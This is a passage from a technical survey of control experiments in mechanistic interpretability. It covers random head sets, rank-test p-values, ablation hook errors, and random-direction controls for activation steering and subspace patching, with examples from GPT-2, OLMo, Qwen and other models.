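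Agreement of this kind is good evidence that a broad conclusion doesn't depend on an arbitrary replacement value. It is less informative about the direction of patching, because zero and mean ablation both start from a clean run and damage it. When the methods disagree, as they did for Bayat Makou and colleagues, averaging the results would mix answers to different questions. Researchers then have to explain which replacement fits their claim.

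Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose using the disagreement as evidence about how components interact. A large interaction is a warning that a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, and its sign suggests what to test next. A negative interaction may indicate redundancy, and a positive one may indicate that the component works only together with others. The sign alone does not identify the relationship, however. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, but ablating an S-inhibition head makes induction heads less helpful and negative name movers less harmful.

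Patching every head of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 288 runs per prompt pair, twice as many as patching in one direction. Testing every pair of heads takes 10,296 runs, and testing every possible group is infeasible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the IOI interactions because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating groups of them. Few other tasks have been studied in this way.

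For a claim about one component, patching in both directions with a matched prompt is usually worth the extra runs. A claim based on only one direction can still be accurate if it is worded to match the experiment. Denoising supports the claim that head 9.9 can add 2.6 logits to a corrupted run, and noising supports the claim that the intact model loses 0.3 logits without it. Neither supports saying, without qualification, that the head is "worth" a certain number of logits.

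## Comparison with other tokens, positions and components

Knowing that head 9.9 can add 2.6 logits to a corrupted run is not enough to tell whether 2.6 is a large effect. Damaging any part of a network can change its output, and damaging some widely used parts disrupts almost everything the network does. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, disabled random groups of five attention heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The model's accuracy at continuing sequences such as the days of the week fell by an average of 57.5 percentage points. Without tests on other heads, a drop of that size would look like evidence that the disabled heads form a mechanism for the task.

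A control intervention is one that should have no effect if the claim about the chosen component is right. Each kind of control rules out a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or insert an unrelated token | Any change to the prompt has this effect | Whether the token's content or its position matters |
| Patch in an activation from an unrelated prompt | Any foreign activation at this site has this effect | Which difference between the two source prompts matters |
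| Patch the same component at other positions | The component has this effect everywhere | Whether the patch just copies the changed input or the finished answer |
| Patch a different component | Every component has this effect | Whether the comparison component is typical |
| Patch random sets of the same size | Removing this many components is enough | Whether the chosen layers are unusually sensitive |
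| Match the random sets by layer as well | Any components in these layers would do | Whether other shared properties explain the effect |
| Match by attention pattern as well | Any heads that attend to the same things would do | Whether the effect is specific to the task |

### Unrelated tokens and unrelated prompts

Suppose the clean prompt is "In July, the Eiffel Tower is in". Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" should change the answer, and replacing "July" with "March" should not. If both replacements lower the logit difference by a similar amount, the model is responding to something other than the landmark.

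A control token has to match the token it is compared with in everything except the property being tested. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tests whether inserting commas into a text helps a model, using an equal number of random content words as the control. The commas go at chosen positions, such as likely clause boundaries, but the content words go at random ones. The paper acknowledges that a difference between the two could come from the token or from its position. Also testing commas at random positions and content words at the chosen ones would separate these explanations.

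In patching, the equivalent control uses the same component but takes the activation from an unrelated prompt. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models combine the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. It patched an activation from a word that the model had combined successfully into a run where the model had failed. This closed 42% of the gap in how often the model's top prediction agreed with the prediction for the unsplit word. Patching in an activation from an unrelated word at the same site closed 1%.

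This rules out the possibility that any foreign activation would help, but the two sources can differ in their endings as well as in success. In the paper's example, the failed word and its successful partner both end in the piece "or", whereas the unrelated word ends in "ble". Some of the 42% might come from the shared ending. A second control, using the activation from another failed word ending in "or", would test this.

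*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches an activation from a correct answer into a run that is producing a false one, and compares the result with two controls. One control takes the activation from a correct answer to a different prompt, to test whether any state from a correct answer would have the same effect. The other takes it from a different false answer to the same prompt, to test whether any change of state would. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) proves formally that the effect of a clean activation cannot by itself establish that a clean source works better than a random one.

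A control patch can also make the model perform worse. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a conflicting prompt reduces the model's preference for the right word over a distractor, and patches from a matched neutral prompt restore it. When the researchers shuffled the patches so that each came from the wrong item, average recovery ranged from −0.58 to −4.16 across models. The shuffled patches clearly don't restore the preference, but subtracting their effect from that of the real patches would inflate the result. If the real patch recovered 0.9 and the control −0.58, the difference of 1.48 would include 0.58 of damage from the control.

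### Other positions and other components

Patching the same component at one position at a time shows whether its effect is local. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) does this in a transformer that predicts from tables of data. With one row to predict, patching the last of 265 positions, which holds the label to be predicted, recovered 100% of the output, and no other position recovered a noticeable amount. With 64 rows to predict, the best of 328 positions recovered little and was not the label position. The paper attributes this to averaging across rows, which leaves no single position with much influence on the score.

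A position can have a larger effect than others for an uninteresting reason. In an early layer, patching the position where two prompts differ is close to replacing the input token, and *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* warns of this for two of its three positions. Patching the last position in a late layer is close to copying the finished answer. In both cases, other positions are a poor comparison, and testing several layers at the same position is more informative.

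Comparisons between components also need a control intervention as large as the one being tested. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for layers that carry out a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They selected the five layers whose activations the system prompt changed most and the five it changed least, then replaced each group's activations with those from a run without the system prompt. Replacing the most-changed layers' activations had the larger effect on the output in 16 of 17 models. But the least-changed layers received activations nearly identical to their own, so replacing them would probably have a smaller effect even if the most-changed layers had no special role.

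In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections (edges) by comparing its edges with ones that are presumably irrelevant. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the score changed. Repeating this gave a null distribution, the range of effects to expect from removing an edge that does nothing useful. An edge in the original circuit is suspect if removing it changes the score no more than removing one of the random edges does. By this test, the published circuits for IOI and the greater-than task both contained unnecessary edges.

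### Random sets and what to match

Most claims about circuits concern groups of components, and the usual control is a random group of the same size. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) patches the 400 highest-ranked edges of a model and compares the drop in performance with the average drop over 20 random draws of 400 edges. This rules out the explanation that patching any 400 edges would lower performance as much. It doesn't account for depth, because the random edges come from the whole model and the chosen ones may cluster in a few sensitive layers.

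*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied "receiver" heads, which focus on a few earlier sentences in a model's reasoning. Ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did. Receiver heads are more common in later layers, so random heads drawn from the whole model would differ from them in depth as well as in attention.

Shi and colleagues call the pool of random circuits the reference distribution and vary it to make the test easier or harder. Giving the random circuits more components makes the test harder. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), an IOI circuit with 0.4% of the model's nodes was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model. The size difference makes this impressive, but the 80% threshold is lenient because it allows one random circuit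 in five to do better.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used the most closely matched control sets. For each group of heads in a model that reads images and text, they drew random heads from the same layers, outside the group. In a second type of control, each replacement also came from the same fifth of heads, ranked by attention to the image, as the head it replaced.

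### The rank test

Once a study has many random sets, it can ask where the chosen set falls among them. With *B* controls, of which *k* have an effect at least as large as the chosen set's, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If the chosen set were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *B* + 1 sets. The 1 in the numerator counts the chosen set itself, so *p* cannot be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.091 for 10 controls, 0.048 for 20, 0.004 for 250 and 0.001 for 1,000. A study with 10 controls therefore cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however large the effect, and a study with 20 reaches it only if the chosen set has a larger effect than every control.

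*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a small transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, by whether they came from a top quark. Rai and Ganguly kept six of the model's 16 main attention heads, set the others to zero, and measured the probability that the model would score a random top-quark jet above a random jet of another kind. This probability was 0.979 for the full model and 0.953 for the six-head circuit.

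They then tried 200 random sets of six heads. The average was 0.869, and eight sets matched or beat the circuit, so *p* = (1 + 8) / (200 + 1) = 0.045.

The random scores had a standard deviation of 0.125, so the circuit scored only 0.67 standard deviations above their mean. If the scores were normally distributed, about a quarter of random sets would score at least that high. But the actual distribution is skewed, with many sets scoring close to the full model and a few scoring far below it. The rank test doesn't assume a particular distribution, so it suits small collections of heads.

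The 0.045 is an estimate. Eight out of 200 is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 8% of all six-head sets, so a new sample could easily give a value above 0.05. There are only 8,008 such sets, and Rai and Ganguly note that testing all of them would give an exact rank.

Most of the random sets also contain part of the circuit. If they come from all 16 heads, they include an average of 2.25 of the circuit's six heads, and only 210 of the 8,008 possible sets include none. The strongest circuit head alone achieves 88.6% of the full model's score, and it appears in three eighths of all sets. The test therefore compares the circuit mostly with sets that overlap it. The 210 sets without circuit heads would show how well the model does without the proposed mechanism.

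### How much one random set can mislead

Many studies use a single random set, which assumes that random sets have similar effects. Xu (2026) tested this assumption in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* using induction, the ability to complete a repeated pattern. The model sees a pair of random tokens, A and B, then filler, then A again, and should predict B. Pythia 1B predicted B 4.05% of the time. Ablating the 11 heads that attended most selectively to the right position reduced accuracy to zero.

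The control was a random set with the same number of heads in each layer. With the random seed Xu first used, ablating this set raised accuracy to 36.05%. With eight other seeds, accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Depending on the seed, removing random heads could nearly eliminate the behaviour or increase it about ninefold. Xu tried to trace the 36% result to particular heads but found no consistent explanation. In OLMo 1B, the eight averages were close together (0.75% to 1.95%), and the original seed was typical.

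Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed enough when the effect is small. But Xu's later paper, which repeats the comparison with ten random sets for several groups of heads, shows that a small effect in one draw is weak evidence that other draws will have small effects. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and task | Chosen heads | One random set | Ten random sets (mean ± SD) |
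|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, sequences | −80.5 | −40.7 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Pythia 1B, sequences | −38.1 | −3.4 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, sequences | −1.7 | −43 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |
| OLMo 1B, IOI (S-inhibition heads) | −32 | +5 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, IOI (name movers) | −18 | −0.6 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |

For the successor heads in OLMo, which appear to continue sequences, the margin over the control shrank from 39.8 points to 23.0. All five heads are in the first layer, where removing almost any heads does serious damage. Xu still considers the effect real but calls the same-layer control a weak null in this case. Removing the chosen heads reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero, so the margin could be larger on a metric that can fall further.

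The Pythia result changed more. One random set lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, so the chosen heads looked about 11 times as important. Over ten random sets the ratio was 1.8, and one set lowered accuracy by 73 points, far more than the chosen heads did. Because at least one of the ten random sets had a larger effect than the chosen heads, *p* cannot be below 2/11, or 0.18.

The name movers in OLMoE did well in comparison with random heads. Xu expresses their advantage as a ratio of 34, but this ratio is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. Small gaps distort normalized recovery in the same way. The chosen heads are about 3.4 standard deviations from the random mean, which is strong evidence but much less striking than the ratio.

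### Visual heads that steer no better than random ones

Kadir and Sonntag tested whether attention heads that attend to the relevant part of an image control the model's answer. They selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways, varying the type of question, the images, and the tokens whose attention they measured, and took the 100 highest-scoring heads each time. They then either steered the heads, forcing them to attend to one region of an image, or masked them, preventing them from attending to the image at all.

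None of the 12 sets of heads steered the model better than its layer-matched random sets (p-values from 0.14 to 1.00). The steering score was the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the right region, minus its probability when they attended to a wrong one. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used a single random set, so almost any result could have looked good or bad depending on which set was drawn.

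Comparing with the average random set would also have been misleading. One discovered set scored 0.173 and its 20 controls averaged −0.086, but two of those controls scored at least 0.173, which gives the *p* of 0.14.

Narrow confidence intervals do not solve this problem. On a separate group of 11 tasks, one discovered set of heads scored 0.139 and one random set scored 0.102. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.025 to 0.049, which excludes zero. The interval covers uncertainty about the test questions for these two sets, but not the variation between random sets, which was many times larger in the main experiment.

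Masking gave a clearer result. All four sets selected by attention from the words of the question reduced the probability of the correct answer more than any of their 20 random sets, but sets selected by attention from the last token of the prompt did not. Kadir and Sonntag increased the number of controls to 250 for the two strongest sets, because with only 20 the p-value could not be small enough to survive correction for 12 comparisons. Both sets had a larger effect than all 250 controls, by 17 to 19 standard deviations.

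The random sets had less image attention than the discovered ones, which could have explained the masking result. But the effect remained after matching the sets on image attention, and masking the 100 heads with the most image attention had an effect of about zero (−0.002, compared with 0.126 for the strongest discovered set). Masking the image attention of whole layers, or of 400 random heads, had an effect of at most 0.025. These checks make general damage an unlikely explanation.

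The steering result may not hold for weaker steering. Kadir and Sonntag used the very strong setting from earlier work, but a pilot with a weaker one suggested that several discovered sets may differ from random sets. Under the strong setting, four sets beat all 20 of their attention-matched controls but failed against the layer-matched ones, so a study with only attention-matched controls would have reported four successes.

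### Wrong hooks, floors and ceilings, and held-out prompts

Even with a good control, an experiment is invalid if it ablates the wrong component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while auditing existing code for GPT-2 small. Each layer's 12 heads produce separate outputs, which the model places side by side and then mixes with a matrix called the output projection. To ablate one head, a researcher has to set its output to zero before this mixing. The code instead zeroed values after the mixing, using a hook (a function that alters activations as the model runs) on the output of the whole attention block.

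Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the projection turns these into their sum and their difference, (4, 2). The correct way to remove the first head is to set its output to zero before the projection, which gives (1, −1). Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives (0, 2), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model sees four random words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should give the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the effects measured by the two methods was 0.057, and no head was among the five most important under both. The result was similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, with a correlation of 0.001. The faulty code runs without errors and produces plausible numbers, so Huang supplies automated tests that check whether a hook changes only the intended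 head's output.

The metric also needs a check for floor and ceiling effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy on the additions cannot fall any further, and accuracy on the copying prompts falls only if the damage is severe enough to change the model's top choice. The correct word's average log probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44, so it could drop substantially without changing accuracy.

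Floors also affect the induction results for Pythia 1B. From a baseline of 4.05%, an ablation can lower accuracy by only about four points but can raise it by as much as 96. Ablating a helpful set of heads and a harmful set would therefore change accuracy by very different amounts, even if their effects on the logits were equally strong. Huang uses log probability, which can rise or fall from either starting point.

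Huang then tested the five heads with the largest effects. Choosing the largest of 144 effects creates its own bias, because even if the measured effects were pure noise, the top five would beat nearly every random five on the prompts used to choose them. Huang therefore chose the heads using 100 prompts and measured both those heads and the control sets on 100 others.

| Heads | Mean loss of log probability on held-out copying prompts | Interval |
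|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| 1,000 random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| 1,000 layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

No control set of either type matched the effect of the chosen heads, so *p* = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The effect recurs on new prompts and is much larger than that of other heads in the same layers.

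These figures average the effects of ablating heads one at a time. Huang could therefore build 1,000 control sets from 144 measurements with almost no extra computation, but the test provides no evidence about what the five heads do together.

Huang tested whether these five heads are specific to copying by subtracting their effect on the addition prompts from their effect on the copying prompts. The difference was 0.139. Ablating the heads lowered the log probability of the correct sum by 0.273, about two thirds as much as on the copying task. GPT-2 small cannot do these sums, so much of the effect probably reflects damage to general language processing. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which fits this explanation. The five include head 0.10, which detects repeated names in IOI, but not the induction head 5.5.

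Compared with random sets, the difference of 0.139 gave a p-value of 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to doing one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and reporting it whatever the result. In that run the difference fell to 0.056, with a p-value of 0.274. In DistilGPT2 it was 0.492, with a p-value of 0.001. The evidence supports a copying-specific effect in DistilGPT2 but not in GPT-2 small, although the chosen heads had clearly larger effects than their matched controls in both models. A difference between tasks is also harder to interpret than a difference between heads, because a loss of 0.1 in log probability need not represent equal damage at −0.83 and at −7.44, the average for addition.

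### When redundancy hides a real component

Intervening on a component that is part of a mechanism can have no more effect than intervening on a random one if other components compensate, as some backup heads do in IOI. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists redundant circuits among the reasons a patch may have little effect, and recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states.

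Xu observed this in a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word mentioned earlier in a text. Four heads in its first layer attended to the code word far more than the others did.

| First-layer heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 |
| A random set | 0.831 |
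| All 16 | 0.129 |

Ablating head 3 alone had the same effect as ablating a random set. Ablating the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by a total of 0.366, while ablating them together lowered it by 0.692. Ablating the four control heads did not affect retrieval, but it raised the model's general prediction error from 1.71 to 1.80, about as much as ablating the chosen four did (1.82). This is good evidence that the chosen group has a special role in retrieval.

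The joint effect of ablating heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 is weaker evidence about head 3, because the other three heads might account for all of it. A direct test would ablate those three, then also ablate either head 3 or a random first-layer head. If head 3 is a redundant part of the mechanism, ablating it should do more damage than ablating the random head.

Redundancy can also inflate the performance of the controls. Rai and Ganguly interpret the wide spread across their random six-head sets as a sign that the jet classifier stores similar information in many places. If so, the eight sets that matched the circuit are alternative routes to the same answer, and the circuit is one of several sufficient sets. Calling it *the* circuit for the task would then be too strong. They accept that it is not unique and argue that its advantage is a clearer internal structure.

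Redundancy is a convincing explanation for a failed comparison only if it is tested further. If the suspected substitutes are redundant, ablating them together should do more damage than ablating random groups of the same size from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that ablating five name-mover candidates for IOI raised accuracy by 7 points, while ablating five S-inhibition candidates lowered it by 33. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy by 53 points and changed the average logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model now preferred the wrong name on average. The combined drop is about twice the 26 points obtained by adding the separate effects, as redundancy predicts. However, Xu's controls were ten random draws of groups of five, so random groups of ten are still needed to show how unusual the combined effect is.

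## Comparison with random directions and randomized networks

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher who ablates five of them can compare the effect with that of ablating other sets of five. Many interventions instead change an activation along a direction, and even GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream has infinitely many directions. Researchers therefore draw comparison directions at random or compute them from altered data. If they found the original direction by a search, they can also repeat the search on a network with random weights.

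### Adding a vector and patching a subspace

Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* × *v*.

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the steering vector, and the coefficient *c* sets the strength. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), researchers collect pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's opinion or contradicting it. They subtract one example's activation from the other's in each pair and average the differences to get the steering vector.

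Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or more chosen directions. For a single direction *v* of length 1, let *p*(A) and *p*(B) be the projections of the activations from prompts A and B, meaning how far each extends along *v*. Patching from A into B gives

*h*(B) + [*p*(A) − *p*(B)] × *v*.

Steering and subspace patching carry different risks. In steering, the researcher chooses the coefficient, so the intervention can be far larger than any change in normal use. In subspace patching, the size of the change comes from real activations, but the direction has often been optimized to produce a large effect.

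### Five controls for a direction

The controls below run roughly from the least to the most strict.

| Control | How researchers build it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Draw a vector at random | Any change at this site has the effect |
| Equal-norm random direction | Rescale the random vector to the same length (norm) as the original | Any change of this length has the effect |
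| Shuffled labels | Swap the two examples in randomly chosen pairs, then recompute the vector | The examples and the procedure produce the effect, whatever the labels |
| Another task | Compute a vector in the same way for a different task | Any task-related vector has the effect |
| Matched disruption | Rescale a random vector until it changes unrelated outputs as much as the original does | Any equally disruptive vector has the effect |

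Random directions are an easy standard to beat because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to the vector being tested. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically differs from 0 by about 0.04.

Equal length also doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, because a network is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions by the KL divergence they cause on unrelated prompts. For small changes, this divergence is approximately

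KL ≈ ½ *c*² *v*ᵀ*Fv*,

where the matrix *F* (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Suppose a steering vector causes a divergence of 0.10 and a random vector of the same length causes 0.025. Because the divergence grows with the square of the strength, the researcher has to double the random vector's length to match them.

### A clear advantage over three kinds of control

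Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj fixed each vector's layer and strength before testing it on new questions with two possible answers. The gain is the change in the probability of the intended answer, counting only those two answers. It averaged 0.124 across 109 settings (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144).

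For each setting, Raj also tested 20 vectors of each of three control types. The pooled figures below combine Raj's per-model results.

| Control | Average gain of the controls | Settings where the real vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-norm random | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Matched disruption | 0.003 | 84% |

The averages near zero rule out the possibility that any disturbance pushes the model toward the intended answer, but they are weaker evidence that the real vector is unusual. Shuffling is equally likely to produce a vector and its reverse, so if reversing a vector reverses its effect, the effects average to zero however strong they are individually. The last column is more informative, and it shows that the real vector failed to exceed the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled ones in 30 of the 109 settings. Raj treats these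 percentages as descriptive because 20 draws estimate that percentile only roughly.

The 109 settings also come from only 28 combinations of model and behaviour, each tested in up to two directions and at several strengths. An interval that treats the settings as independent would therefore be too narrow, although a gain of 0.124 would probably remain well above zero.

A vector can be specific in this sense and still have side effects. At the settings meant to limit the loss on three standard benchmarks to three percentage points, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. Reversing the vector is another useful check. When the models wrote free text, a language model judge rated their tendency to hallucinate at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which looks more like general disturbance than control of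 the behaviour. By contrast, the ratings for sycophancy were 1.35 with the reversed vector, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the original vector.

### Shuffled vectors that resemble the original

Luo and colleagues tested a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They drew 320 directions of each control type and scaled every direction to cause a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 on unrelated prompts. The CAA vector raised the log odds of the intended answer by 4.23.

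| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Controls at least as strong as the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Random, within the eight dimensions where activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's. In this model, unlike in Raj's experiments, a disturbance of this size tends to favour the intended answer whatever its direction.

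The real vector beat both kinds of random direction at the study's threshold of 0.01. It missed that threshold against the shuffled vectors, with a rank-test p-value of (1 + 4) / 321 = 0.016. But the four shuffled vectors that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they pointed in similar directions.

It is easy to see how shuffling can produce copies. If the activation difference were identical in every pair, random swaps would give the original vector multiplied by a positive or negative number. Rescaling would then restore its strength, and every control would be either the original vector or its exact reverse, unless the swaps cancelled completely. Real differences vary, but they often share a large component. Luo and colleagues estimate the resulting spread of cosines with

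*A* = (root-mean-square projection of the pair differences onto their average direction) / (root-mean-square length of the pair differences).

For this vector, *A* was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Collecting more pairs shortens the average shuffled vector, but rescaling reverses this, so the problem remains. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

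The shuffled-label control is therefore strict partly because some of its vectors still contain the signal they are supposed to lack. This may also explain why Raj's vectors stood out less often from shuffled vectors than from random ones matched for disruption. Luo and colleagues do not think this makes the p-value invalid, because its validity depends on whether the two labels in a pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. They recommend publishing the distribution of cosines with the p-value, which requires no more model runs.

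Their 960 control directions also show how little a large effect says about the exact direction.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 is about 73 degrees away from the real vector, yet such directions had nearly three quarters of its effect. The three control types differ in more than their cosines, so the table does not isolate the effect of alignment. Even so, it is hard to argue from these effect sizes alone that the model represents sycophancy along this particular vector.

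### The same control gives different answers in two models

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with worked examples of a task. The study added each vector to the model's activations on prompts whose examples had scrambled answers, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish word for "cat". An effect of 1 equals the gain from replacing the last token's activations at the chosen layer and all later layers with those from the unscrambled prompt.

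In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish had an effect of 0.824, compared with −0.316 to 0.085 for four comparison directions of the same length. In Qwen, the vector for changing present tense to past had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and 0.612 to 0.665 for three structured directions.

Two of the three structured directions were differences between activations on correct and scrambled prompts for the same task, so it is not surprising that they helped. The third, a vector from another task, is a more serious problem for a claim of specificity, because it had no obvious reason to work and still did better than the target vector. A comparison with only a random direction would not have revealed this. The study used one task, one layer and 64 test prompts per model, so the contrast may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

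Llama's vector passed every direction control, but it was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and scrambled activations at that layer. Qwen's was 77 times as long. When scaled down to the typical length, the vectors had effects of only 0.017 in Llama and 0.007 in Qwen. Replacing the activation at that layer with the one from the correct prompt also had almost no effect (−0.015 and 0.014). At very large lengths, the target vector's effect in Llama is clearly different from that of the control directions, but this is poor evidence that the model normally carries the task along this direction at this layer.

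### Specific effects with the wrong interpretation

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, steered three models that answer whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. For each model they built one vector from statements about pneumonia, one from X-rays with and without it, and one from affirmative and negative answers unrelated to disease. They compared each vector with 20 random vectors of equal length.

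The score was F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. All three vectors for the model CheXOne and two of the three for MedGemma gave scores within or near the range of the random vectors. MedGemma's third vector, made from pneumonia statements, raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868 and stood out from the random vectors.

That gain disappeared when Farina and colleagues used other images to choose the best threshold for a positive answer in each condition. MedGemma then scored 0.891 without steering and 0.885 with it. The vector had mostly made the model more likely to say yes, which changing the threshold also does. The vector from affirmative answers had raised the score by a similar amount at the original threshold, to 0.873.

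For the third model, NV-Reason, the gains from the two disease vectors remained at the new thresholds, with F1 rising from 0.769 to 0.862 and 0.873. The starting F1 of 0.769 is the same as answering yes to every image would give, because the test set contains 390 images with pneumonia and 234 without. The random vectors were scored only at the original threshold, so the gains at the new thresholds have no matching control.

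Luo and colleagues found another way to misread a steering effect. They tested their vectors on 64 science facts, each with one prompt where the user asserts a wrong answer and one where the user asserts the right answer. In both models and with both scoring methods, steering against sycophancy raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, it also lowered that score when the user was right. This pattern is more consistent with vectors that make the model contradict the user than with vectors that make it more truthful. Testing more random directions would not have revealed this, because that comparison only tests whether an effect is larger than chance.

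### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related problem for subspace patching. A patch can change the output as if it had altered a variable the model uses, but do so through a normally inactive pathway. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their toy network takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals *x*. The first value is disconnected because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third normally carries *x* to the output.

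Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two hidden values, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).

1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the source run and (1, 0, 1) in the receiving run.
2. Their projections onto the direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched hidden values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

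Variation in the disconnected value has activated the dormant one, so the output changes exactly as if the patch had replaced the input, even though the third value is still 1.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands its input to 3,072 hidden values and maps them back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space don't affect the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in IOI, using pairs of prompts with the two names in opposite orders. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. They wanted the model to treat the names as if they were in the other order and so give the subject's name. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and one in the residual stream just after it.

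The fractional logit difference decrease is the fall in the logit difference divided by its value before the patch. At 100%, the two names have equal logits. Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the subject's name.

| What the patch replaces at the last token | Fractional logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
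| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, but most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. Patching all the hidden values, which include this direction, slightly favours the correct answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. A random direction in the MLP would almost certainly have a smaller effect than the trained one, so a comparison with random directions would have supported the wrong conclusion.

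### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how the network represents information, and object to the test and the metric.

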